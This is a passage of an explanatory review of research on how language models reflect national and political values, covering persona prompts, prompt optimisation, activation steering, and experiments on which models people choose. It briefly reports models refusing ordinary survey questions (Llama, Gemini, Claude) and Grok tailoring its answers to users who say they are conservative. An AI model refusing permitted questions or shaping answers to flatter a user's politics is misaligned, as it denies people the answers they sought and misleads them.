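Telling DeepSeek-V3 that it was an average person from China moved its scores only part of the way towards China's. Without a nationality, the model was 313.94 points from China, further than any other model in the study. With the prompt, it was 189.24 points away, so about 60% of the gap remained. Most of the improvement came from two dimensions: individualism, which fell from 80 to 7, and indulgence, which fell from 78 to 39. Its uncertainty avoidance score didn't change, and its long-term orientation score moved 10 points further from China's.

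DeepSeek-V3 ended up closer to China when told that it was Iranian (163 points away) than when told that it was Chinese. It also ended up closer to Iran when told that it was Chinese (82 points away) than when told that it was Iranian (137). The prompts seem to have moved the model towards a general idea of a non-Western country more than towards China or Iran.

Prompting backfired overall for two countries, France and Iran. Five of the eight models moved away from France when told that they were French, and the models' total distance from France grew by 14%. All eight, including France's Mistral Large, ended up closer to the United States than to France. Five models also moved away from Iran, although the total distance grew by only 4%.

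Small changes in answers can have large effects on these scores. If a model's average answer to one question shifts by one step on the five-point scale, its score on a dimension moves by 25 to 40 points. In the study, differences on each dimension came largely from one or two questions. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact distance between any one model and country.

### Prompts written by a program

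The prompts so far were single sentences that researchers wrote by hand, so better prompts might close more of the gap. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested this in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026). They used DSPy, software that optimises the instructions in a prompt.

One language model proposes several versions of the instruction. The software tries each one on the model that will answer the survey, places the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and calculates their average distance from the real countries. It then uses these scores to look for better instructions. The team optimised the prompts on 80% of the countries and tested them on the other 20%. They did this five times, so that every country was in a test set once.

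The table gives average distances for five open-weight models. The hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. The last column shows results for the best of the four optimisation set-ups.

| Model | No country | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
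| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Across the five models, the hand-written prompt removed about 40% of the distance and the optimised prompt about 54%, so optimisation removed about a quarter of the distance that remained after the hand-written prompt. Optimisation made Llama 3.3 worse, and when a very small model proposed the instructions, the results were on average no better than with the hand-written prompt.

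The gains again depended on the country. The optimised prompt moved the larger GPT-OSS model 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 units closer to the United States, which it was already much nearer to. Some countries remained far from their real position, and some optimised prompts reduced the average distance while increasing it for particular countries.

Eren and colleagues tested the prompts on new countries but not on new questions, so an optimised prompt may have improved the model's answers to these ten questions without helping with anything else. An ordinary user couldn't optimise a prompt this way, although a company that builds a chatbot could do it once for all its customers.

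### Saying where you are from

Someone who uses a chatbot is more likely to mention that she comes from Jordan than to tell the model that it is Jordanian. Haslett and colleagues didn't test this, but Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) did in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 questions from the WVS to four models for each of 13 countries, in a language spoken there, with three ways of mentioning the country:

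- the user says "I am from Jordan";
- the user tells the model to answer as if it were from Jordan;
- the user asks how someone from Jordan would answer.

For each question, the researchers measured the distance between the model's answer and the distribution of answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column shows the distances when the question was asked in English without naming a country.

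| Model | No country | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Telling GPT-5.4 and Qwen "I am from" a country made almost no difference. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but it removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's distance. Asking the question in the country's language without naming the country moved three of the four models slightly further from that language's speakers.

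The remaining distances look worse than they are, because a single answer can't match a population that disagrees. Even the best possible answer is 0.5 away from a country split evenly between the two ends of a scale. The scores are better for comparing prompts than for judging how much of the problem a prompt solves.

Telling a model "I am from" a particular country had a small effect, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel saw large shifts when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The smaller effect may be appropriate, since people within a country vary so much that nationality is a weaker hint about a user's opinions.

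Wedgwood and colleagues tested only predictions of opinion, not advice. A woman in Amman who asks how a Jordanian would feel about moving a parent into a care home may get an accurate description of Jordanian opinion. If she then asks what she should do, the answer could still reflect the model's usual values.

Their results also suggest that studies using the map report larger effects because of the questions it includes. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's distance fell by 0.19 on questions about religion and science, compared with 0.07 overall, while Qwen's answers to questions about democracy and trust got slightly worse. The map's ten questions cover the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality, where national differences are large and well known, but not elections or confidence in the courts. Prompting probably looks more effective on the map than it would on a broader set of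 questions.

### Other limits that experiments have shown

The experiments above measured partial movement and uneven results across countries directly. They also offer evidence of three other problems.

The first is stereotyping. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, GPT-5 scored 88 on individualism when answering as an American and 92 as a French person, but between −4 and 13 as a person from Japan, China, India or Iran. It treated Western countries as individualist and the others as collectivist, and the Japanese prompt reduced its 255-point distance from Japan by only 2.5 points. Wedgwood and colleagues found subtler errors. GPT-5.4 overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science, and it missed Chinese respondents' unusually high trust in their institutions. They also cite Durmus and colleagues (2023), who found that prompting with a country can lead models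 to justify their answers with stereotypes.

A more detailed persona doesn't necessarily solve this. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) tests narrower identities, such as a Chinese Buddhist, but cites evidence that improvised personas can introduce biases. Lee and colleagues suspect that the effect of religion on their models' tradition scores partly reflects a stereotype too.

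The second problem is sensitivity to wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* asked 12 models the map's ten questions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, without mentioning any country. Tone alone moved Mistral's 7B model, the extreme case, by 2.4 units, and one small Qwen model by only 0.11. In Tao and colleagues' study, by comparison, naming the country brought GPT-4o an average of 0.85 units closer to the real population. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually only slightly. For 42% of model-question pairs, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the typical difference between models.

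An older example comes from *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis. Johnson, who also led the 2022 study of GPT-3's American values, asked Google's LaMDA about family in 2022, and its answers differed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Newer models may handle this better, but a user who likes the result of one prompt still can't assume that a similar prompt would give the same result.

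The third problem is refusals. In the study of tone, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 wordings. Adding a nationality to the prompt has mixed effects. It led more of the models tested by Haslett and colleagues to complete the WVS items. But when Wedgwood and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict answers for a named country, it gave a usable answer to 79% of questions, compared with 85% when they named no country. Its refusals were most common in Arabic, so Arabic-speaking users, whose opinions are furthest from its default, would also have got the fewest answers.

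None of these experiments tested whether a prompt makes Chinese models discuss dissidents or censored events. Telling DeepSeek it is Norwegian probably wouldn't get it to state facts that its developer trained it to withhold, but this is a guess.

### Limits that are only argued

A prompt's effect might also fade during a long conversation. Someone who asks for a Vietnamese point of view may find after twenty messages that the model has returned to its usual one. This is plausible, but the experiments here used single survey questions, so they don't show whether it happens. Eren and colleagues list longer dialogues among the settings where their improvements may not hold, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* also leaves the effect of longer interaction open.

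Users also have to know what to ask for. Johnson argues that people's worldviews shape which questions they put to a model and what they notice in the answers. If so, people who don't realise that a model has a slant won't try to correct it. The large differences between "I am from" and "How would someone" for some models show that phrasing matters. But these studies had no human users, so they don't show how many people would think of the more effective phrasing or recognise a caricature of their own country.

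Better survey answers also may not lead to better help. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's answers to a values survey may not predict its behavior in everyday use, such as drafting an email or giving advice.

Prompts may work better if they describe a person's values instead of her nationality. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that naming a country only partially shifts answers, and it builds its personas from individual people's value positions. To do the same, a user would have to describe her own values accurately.

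### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Anyone who has a model's weights can also use activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used it to move three small open-weight models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

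They began with 600 short dilemmas, each with two options. In one example, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with days off that employees can choose, and the model has to support or oppose the policy. For half of the dilemmas, the team recorded the model's internal signals when the text contained the option at one end of an axis, such as the secular one, and again when it contained the option at the other end. If a⁺ and a⁻ are these two sets of signals, the average of a⁺ − a⁻ gives a direction v inside the model. To steer the model, the team changed its signals h in four layers to

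h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A negative α moves the model the other way, towards tradition. They then tested the steered model on the other half of the dilemmas.

Steering worked, but for every unit the models moved along the intended axis, they also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other one. A developer who wanted to make a model more religious for Indian users would also change its attitudes to trust, petitions and homosexuality. Some of this is realistic, because the two axes have a correlation of 0.47 among real countries. But if the axes have similar spreads, that correlation would predict a movement of only about half a unit along the other axis.

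Combining steering with a prompt that described a typical person from the country brought the models closer to the four target countries, on average, than either method did alone. In Llama, it also reduced the sideways movement from 0.72 to 0.53. However, Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 61% to 53% in the worst case, and Qwen's from 73% to 70%. With the detailed description, Llama also refused 30% of ordinary survey questions, compared with 10% when the prompt only named the country. The dilemmas are also an imperfect measure of values. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the original survey questions and matching dilemmas, their choices agreed reliably on only six of the ten topics.

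Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the user no longer has to write a prompt. Tao and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on culturally relevant data improved a model's fit, but note that few people have the resources for it. Tests of models already built for particular countries or languages are less encouraging. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three such models with the four general models, using the prompt that asks for a prediction.

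- Airavata, a model fine-tuned for Hindi, moved 0.031 closer to Indian opinion. Claude moved 0.032, Qwen 0.042, GPT-5.4 0.093 and Gemini 0.108.
- YandexGPT-5-Lite, a Russian model, moved 0.010 closer to Russian opinion, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.081. When told to answer as a Russian, the Russian model did slightly better than GPT-5.4, at 0.020 and 0.012.
- Jais-2, a model for Arabic speakers, moved 0.022 further from opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. All four general models moved closer.

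These numbers measure how far a prompt moved each model from its own default answers in English, so they don't show that the local models reflect their countries worse. A Russian model that already answered much like Russians would have little room to improve and would get a low score. The local models are also much smaller than the general ones, so they may be worse at predicting what people think.

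AceGPT, an open-weight model that its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* couldn't place it on the map. When the study filled in a neutral answer as an illustration, AceGPT's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. The test was in English, which may have put an Arabic model at a disadvantage.

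To test national fine-tuning fairly, researchers would train one open-weight model on a country's opinions and measure how closely its answers match those of the country's people before and after training, using questions that weren't in the training data. The two comparisons of finished models don't do this, so they show only that a model built for a country doesn't necessarily answer like that country's people.

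### A prompt or a different model

Prompting is free, takes effect immediately, and works with whatever model a user already has. She can ask for a Jordanian view of one question and a Danish view of the next, which she couldn't do by settling on a national model. Haslett and colleagues found that prompting can also change answers more than switching developers does. The developer's country hardly mattered when Wedgwood and colleagues asked models for a prediction. The Chinese model Qwen and the three American models all ended up between 0.27 and 0.29 from the real populations.

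Choosing a different model can still achieve more than a prompt, if users don't choose by nationality. *The American Ghost in the Machine* reports every model's distance from every country, with and without a prompt, so users can look up the closest match for each country.

| Country | Closest model without a prompt | Closest model with the country's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | DeepSeek-V3.1 (52) | GPT-4.1 (75) |
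| Iran | Llama 3.1 (68) | GPT-4 (74) |
| India | Llama 3.1 (79) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (81) |
| France | Llama 3.1 (82) | GPT-4 (129) |
| Japan | GPT-4 (111) | GPT-4 (74) |
| China | GPT-4 (121) | Claude Opus 4 (135) |

For five of the six countries, the closest match was an unprompted model, and it never came from that country. A Chinese model was closest to Americans, and an American model was closest to Chinese people. Without a prompt, the two DeepSeek models were the furthest of the eight from China, and Mistral Large was the furthest from France.

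Some of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much, particularly for India and Iran. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 also did well partly because their default scores were moderate on most dimensions, which kept them fairly close to several countries. A French user who picked Llama 3.1 would have got a model slightly closer to India than to France, and closer still to Iran. She would also have needed the study's results to find it, whereas she could have tried a prompt without knowing how any of the models scored.

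## Experiments on which model people choose

Even if another model better matches a user's values, she has to recognise the match and care enough to switch. Researchers can test this by offering people several models and recording which one they choose. The experiments below all used American participants, and most concern the divide between Democrats and Republicans, not national values. They are still relevant to national values, because Americans know their parties well and feel strongly about them. If party loyalty hardly affected which model Americans chose, a country's average survey answers probably wouldn't either.

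### Four AI systems and a reward for accuracy

The most direct test is in *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, a 2026 working paper by Michael Heseltine and colleagues. A companion paper from largely the same team, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), reports the test's main figures and uses them to set up a simulation of competing models.

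Heseltine's team had 1,884 Americans judge the output of four AI systems. Participants later picked one of the systems for a task that paid them for accurate answers. They saw either the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and started with either political or general knowledge questions.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Anthropic's Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid task.

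If there were only two systems, one that suited Democrats and one that suited Republicans, and a share P of each party picked the one that suited it, the gap would be P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1. A gap of 10.3 points would mean that about 55% of each party picked the system that suited it. A gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% did, leaving about 40% with the system that suited the other party better. Törnberg and colleagues use the same simplification, but participants had four systems to choose from, and the companion paper doesn't give each party's share for each one.

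The partisan gap was larger in the paid task, but payment didn't necessarily cause the increase, because the paid task also came later, after participants had seen the systems' output. A Republican who picks Grok when money is at stake may still be trying to choose the more accurate system. If she believes that Grok gets 80% of answers right and Claude 70%, she should expect to earn more by choosing Grok, wherever that belief came from. Payment should discourage people from choosing a system only to show which side they are on, but it doesn't discourage them from choosing a politically congenial system because they think it is right more often.

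Advocates of choice are thinking of other questions, such as whether to smack a disobedient child, which people answer differently because their values differ. When a question has a correct answer, a model's politics are a good reason to choose it only if they help predict its accuracy.

Participants also tended to return to a system they had preferred earlier. In all, 71% did so, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random among four. The parameters that Törnberg and colleagues report imply a repeat rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. So brand names strengthened the tendency, but most people returned to the same system even when they didn't know whose it was. They may have liked its answers or just stuck with what they knew.

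### Brand names and actual answers

The companion paper doesn't report the party gaps separately for participants who saw brand names and those who didn't, so it can't show whether Republicans picked Grok for its answers or for its "anti-woke" reputation. A study in which nobody knew which model had written which answer helps separate these two explanations.

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and asked them to judge how each answer slanted. They collected 180,126 judgements, about 18 per person. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Marginal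 Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces the researchers' abstract, which reports that one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

These are perceptions of slant, and a true statement can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it. But choice should depend on perceptions, since users can act only on the differences they notice. A Republican who wanted a conservative model and judged only by the answers would have found little to choose from.

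She would have had particular reason to avoid Grok. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing of any major model released by late summer 2025. If Republicans still preferred Grok to its rivals at that time, its brand must have mattered more to them than its answers.

By 2026 Grok's answers had moved closer to its right-leaning reputation. The Decoder reports a test in which Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and presented both sides in the other 57%. An American progressive who wanted a model that argued her side would therefore have found DeepSeek's Chinese model almost as suitable as OpenAI's.

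Models also adapt their answers to the user. Törnberg and Schimmel's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six systems with scripted users who differed only in the political identity they revealed. Grok adapted its answers to conservatives but gave liberals centrist ones, even on topics where the user had expressed no opinion, such as gun control. Claude refused most users. It engaged with conservatives more often than with others but did not adapt its answers to their views.

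Republicans who choose Grok may therefore get answers they like, at least after they say they are conservative. Claude's political answers seem less likely to attract Democrats if it declines to give most of them an answer. They may prefer Claude for its reputation or for reasons unrelated to politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* also found that systems' behaviour changed between versions, so users who rely on a brand's reputation may be relying on how an earlier version behaved.

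A developer's reputation can also change with little connection to its models' answers. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Yet when the names were hidden, people of both parties had judged OpenAI's models to be the most slanted towards Democrats.

### Interest in a more neutral model

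Westwood and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to be neutral would make people more willing to use it. With the instruction, the models' answers were more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. Republican users also reported modestly more interest in using the models in future, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution.

This supports the idea that a prompt can partly substitute for switching models. A short instruction made the same developer's product more attractive to the people whom its usual answers suited least. But people can easily say they are interested without acting on it, and the study didn't record whether anyone went on to use a model more or left a rival for it.

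Many people may not want a model that shares their values. Hall reports in Free Systems that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers on politics, which for Democrats meant answers that leaned less towards their own side. If most users want this, competition should push developers towards neutral models, and having a separate model for each set of values would appeal mainly to a minority.

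Still, Hall sees a benefit in such a market. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that having different models for different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also asked whether it is good if the AI you choose "only tells you things you already believe". It is easier to test whether people would choose such an AI than whether doing so is good.

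### Choosing between two fact-checkers

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave Americans a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, both running on GPT-5.1. They instructed each chatbot to reflect its side's principles, let it search only news sites with the same leaning, and required it to consult an independent fact-checker such as Snopes where possible.

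Participants saw examples of the news outlets each bot would use, but nobody told them that one bot was liberal and the other conservative. The left-leaning bot's list included The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning bot's list included Fox News and Breitbart. In the second of two experiments, 293 people picked a bot and used it to check eight political headlines.

| Participants | Chose the left-leaning bot | Chose the right-leaning bot |
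|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

The gap between liberals and conservatives is 53 points, more than twice the largest party gap in Heseltine and colleagues' experiment. Participants could see little difference between the two bots except their sources. Real AI systems also differ in skill, style and speed, which probably weakens the effect of politics.

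Politics can't explain the whole pattern, though, because three quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot. Perhaps they thought its outlets did better journalism. Conservatives were 40 points more likely than moderates to choose the right-leaning bot, while liberals were only 13 points less likely. More than a third of conservatives did not choose the bot meant to suit them.

In the first experiment, 412 participants used both bots, one after the other. Participants in the second experiment, a different group, chose their own bot and saw much less political distance between themselves and the bot they used. Advocates of choice hope for this effect, but it didn't require a second developer, because both bots used the same American model with different instructions and sources.

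### What a congenial fact-checker did to people's judgement

He and colleagues measured how much participants trusted each headline, on a five-point scale, before and after talking to the bot. This shows whether participants moved towards the truth, though it doesn't count how many headlines they classified correctly.

Trust in a headline rose by about one point when a bot correctly called it true and fell by about 0.8 points when a bot correctly called it false. In the first experiment, where everyone used both bots, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot shared the participant's politics, but the researchers describe the difference as negligible. They found no such difference for false headlines.

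The bot's politics mattered more when a true headline favoured the other side. Participants' trust in these headlines rose less when they saw the bot as politically distant than when they saw it as moderately close. A bot they saw as very close had no detectable advantage over a moderately close one. Someone who wants to accept unwelcome facts may therefore do well to avoid a bot she sees as an opponent, but she doesn't need one that fully shares her outlook.

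Whether the bot was right mattered far more. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. When a bot wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The left-leaning bot was correct on about 88–91% of true headlines and 90–91% of false ones, compared with about 80–86% and 85–91% for the right-leaning bot. A conservative who picked the right-leaning bot therefore got somewhat more wrong verdicts, and participants generally moved towards a verdict whether it was right or wrong.

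The loss of accuracy would probably be greater outside the experiment, because the requirement to consult fact-checkers kept both bots fairly accurate. A bot that relied on partisan news alone could be wrong much more often. Participants also had no financial reason to care about accuracy, since everyone received a flat $4.

The daughter who wanted a model to agree with her about the care home ran a similar risk. The loss in this experiment was small, and it came from the sources available to the bot, not from any intention to mislead.

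### When a mismatch in values matters

Fact-checking is a hard case for the view that people need a model with their own values, because everyone has a reason to want the same verdict on whether a headline is true. How much to spend on defence is a better test. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 336 Americans to discuss this question with one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 Turbo and gave the same facts about the budget, but one framed them to favour lower spending, one to favour higher spending, and one neutrally. Before and after at least six exchanges, participants rated how much they wanted to spend.

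On average, people moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. But about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases. Some of those who resisted moved further in the direction they already leaned. People whose values fitted the chatbot's framing tended to be easier to persuade.

This is an exploratory study of one policy. The finding about resistance comes partly from the researchers' reading of the conversations, and 178 of the 514 people they recruited dropped out or didn't complete enough exchanges. Still, together with the fact-checking result, the finding suggests that people care more about a model's values when deciding what they want than when finding out what is true.

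It also suggests a drawback to choosing a congenial model, which may more easily change the user's mind. A developer with its own aims, such as a defence company, could benefit from first offering a model whose values its users recognise. But Wise and colleagues assigned chatbots to participants, so they didn't test whether people who choose a congenial one become more open to it.

### An American label and a Chinese label

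In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst ran an experiment on the national origin of AI models, described in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). They told participants that a company had just released a new model. About half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and the rest that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. All of them actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

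The sample matched the US adult population on age, sex and ethnicity. The team excluded 40 people who couldn't correctly recall what they had read about the model, leaving 403. So the results describe people who noticed the label, which many users of a real product might not notice.

Before the conversation, participants rated their trust that the model was well-meaning and honest (human-like trust) and that it worked well (functionality trust). The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the American label. At that difference, a random participant with the "American" model would have higher human-like trust than a random participant with the "Chinese" model about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Functionality trust was the same for both labels.

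The participants then debated one of two statements with the model, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The model argued against the participant's view for three rounds. Participants' average agreement with the model rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The label made no detectable difference to this change. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.28 standard deviations for the two topics together, although the evidence on surveillance alone was weaker. Participants argued with both models in much the same way. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the model or its origin, four under the American label and six under the Chinese one.

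People normally choose a model before they have talked to it much, so the ratings before the conversation are more relevant to user choice. Someone who wanted a tool for spreadsheets would have had no reason to avoid the Chinese model, since she expected it to work as well, but she might prefer a model that she believes means well if she wanted advice about her mother. Liu and colleagues didn't offer anyone both models, though, so they can't say how many people would have acted on a difference in trust of this size.

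The experiment also shows how people could sort themselves by country without getting models that better match their values. Both groups had the same model, but one group trusted it less. If Americans avoid Chinese models and Chinese users avoid American ones because of such labels, the two groups will end up with different developers even if every model gives the same answers.

Americans who used a "Chinese" model were as open to its arguments as those who used an "American" one. A user can distrust a foreign developer and still be persuaded by its model, so a label showing where a model comes from may not protect her much.

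### From parties to countries

None of these experiments offered the same models to people in more than one country, so they cannot measure national sorting, which is a difference between countries. They can show that Americans trust a model slightly less when it is labeled Chinese, but not whether people in China prefer Chinese models, or what someone in Nairobi does when every available model is foreign. Opinion polls in several countries about whose AI people trust can fill part of this gap.

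The American participants also had unusually good clues to each bot's politics. They knew Fox News and The Guardian, and the researchers had built the two fact-checkers so that each one's list of outlets matched its politics. A model's nationality is a much poorer guide to its moral values, since Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models lean towards American opinion almost as much as American models do.

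Even users who care strongly about values can't choose a model by them if the models hardly differ. Törnberg and colleagues point out that a gap in choices can come from strong feelings about a subtle difference or from mild feelings about a large one. In their formula, a small gap is roughly proportional to how much people care multiplied by how far apart the models seem. If people cared as much about national values as Heseltine's participants cared about party politics, but the models seemed only a tenth as far apart, the gap of 19.9 points would shrink to about 2.

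American and Chinese models differ noticeably when users ask about Chinese dissidents or leaders. If any users choose between them based on values, the effect should be easiest to find among people who use them for politics.

Price and convenience probably weaken sorting outside the laboratory. Choosing a fact-checker took a moment and cost nothing, whereas a real user may have to pay for a subscription or give up a chatbot that remembers her past conversations. The model whose values she prefers may also write poor Swahili. On the other hand, real users have months to discover how a model leans, while people in these experiments had about an hour at most, and only about 20 minutes in the fact-checking task. The American gaps are therefore a weak guide to the size of any national ones, which could be larger or smaller.

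Choosing a model by its politics could also lead people away from models that reflect their country's values. For example, French conservatives might prefer Grok to Mistral because they find it closer to their political views. Experiments on Americans alone can't show how common this is.

### Varying country, price and quality together

None of the experiments described here varied a model's country, price and quality together. Liu and colleagues changed only the country on the label. The experiment by He and colleagues compared two free bots with the same developer but different slants. Neither design can show how much accuracy or money people would give up for a model from their own country.

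A conjoint experiment, which market researchers use to find out what buyers value in a product, could do this. Participants would see pairs of models with randomly chosen features and pick one from each pair. The usual analysis gives each model a score,

score = h × home + v × values − p × price + q × accuracy,

where "home" is 1 if the developer comes from the participant's country and 0 otherwise, and "values" measures how closely the model's answers match hers. The greater the difference between two scores, the more likely people are to pick the model with the higher one. The numbers h, v, p and q come from the choices people make.

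As an invented example, suppose h is 0.4 and p is 0.1 per dollar of monthly price. People would pay up to $4 a month more for a model from home, other things being equal. If q is 0.08 per percentage point of accuracy, they would choose a foreign model over one from home when the foreign model is more than five points more accurate.

The distinction between h and v matters most for the argument about national values. If h is high and v is near zero, people want a developer from their own country but don't care whether the model shares their outlook. With a high v and an h near zero, they want a model that shares their values and will accept any that does, including a foreign model with a suitable prompt. To separate the two, the researchers would have to include Chinese models with American priorities and American models with Chinese ones, and let participants read some answers before choosing.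 They would also need participants in several countries and, ideally, a real subscription at the end, so that a bad choice has consequences.

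## Opinion polls and usage records

The choice experiments included only Americans, but opinion polls and usage records cover many more countries. These polls and records show which countries' AI people trust and which models they use, though they can't isolate a preference for certain values as an experiment can.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 13,696 adults in 12 countries, between February and May 2026, how much they trust the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. (The median is the figure for the middle of the 12 countries, so Singapore counts for as much as Pakistan.)

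China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than both of the others. In the remaining six countries, at least two of the three were roughly tied for most trusted.

Pew's 2025 survey found the opposite order, with the EU first, the United States second and China third. The two surveys don't show a trend, because the 2025 survey covered 25 other countries. The 2026 countries are mostly middle-income, and people in such countries tend to view China more favourably than people in rich ones. The 2025 group included France, Germany, Italy and at least six other EU members, according to Pew Research Center, which means many respondents were rating a body their own country belongs to.

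Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from choosing its country's models. A student in Dhaka might trust China to write sensible rules and still use ChatGPT because it helps most with her essays. The answers may also reflect people's opinions of the country more than their views on AI. In Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

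In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own state more than any of the three powers. About 80% of people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own state, but at most about 40% did in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, Peru, Colombia and Chile. People who trust their own state most may not want to choose a foreign model whose values suit them. They might prefer their government to set rules for all available models, which would bring national values into AI without any choice by users.

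### Capable but less trusted

Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, about the models themselves and published the results in June 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* that respondents in 11 of the countries put China ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. According to Futurism, only Americans, Japanese, Indians and Vietnamese put the United States ahead.

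Constantin (2026) writes in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* that a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries thought China was ahead. That is probably too strong. Chen puts the figure for Canada, Britain and France at at least 40%, which can be enough for a lead when many people choose neither country. In the United States, for example, 51% named their own country, 24% named China and a quarter named neither.

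China did much worse on trust. Public First subtracted the share of people who distrust a country's AI from the share who trust it. Japan came first with +22 and the United States second with +16, while China was tenth with −8. These scores don't show how many people have an opinion. A score of −8 could mean that 40% trust Chinese AI and 48% distrust it, or that 10% trust it and 18% distrust it.

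This doesn't contradict Pew's finding that China was the most trusted regulator, because the two polls covered mostly different countries and asked different questions. Of the countries GZERO Media (2026) lists for the Public First poll, only Singapore was also in Pew's 2026 survey. People can also have confidence in a government's rules and still doubt its companies' products.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split between capability and trust in their experiment. Americans thought a model labelled as Chinese was less well-meaning but expected it to work just as well. If most people want a tool that works, distrust may not stop them from using it.

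### Which countries use DeepSeek

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's share of AI use in the second half of 2025 was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek was also popular in Iran, and Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Few people used it in North America and Europe, and hardly anyone did in Israel or South Korea.

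Microsoft measures AI use with anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for devices, operating systems, internet access and population. It presumably estimates DeepSeek's share from the same data. The estimate for China looks high, since Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance also compete there, and the data may cover computer users better than phone users. Microsoft also sells AI services, so it has an interest in the results.

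Even if the estimates are rough, access explains the pattern better than values do. It seems unlikely that half of Cuba's AI users picked DeepSeek because its answers to moral questions resemble their own. In Cuba, Belarus, Russia and Iran, American services face restrictions or people have limited access to foreign technology. DeepSeek's chatbot was also free and didn't require a credit card.

### Downloads and requests

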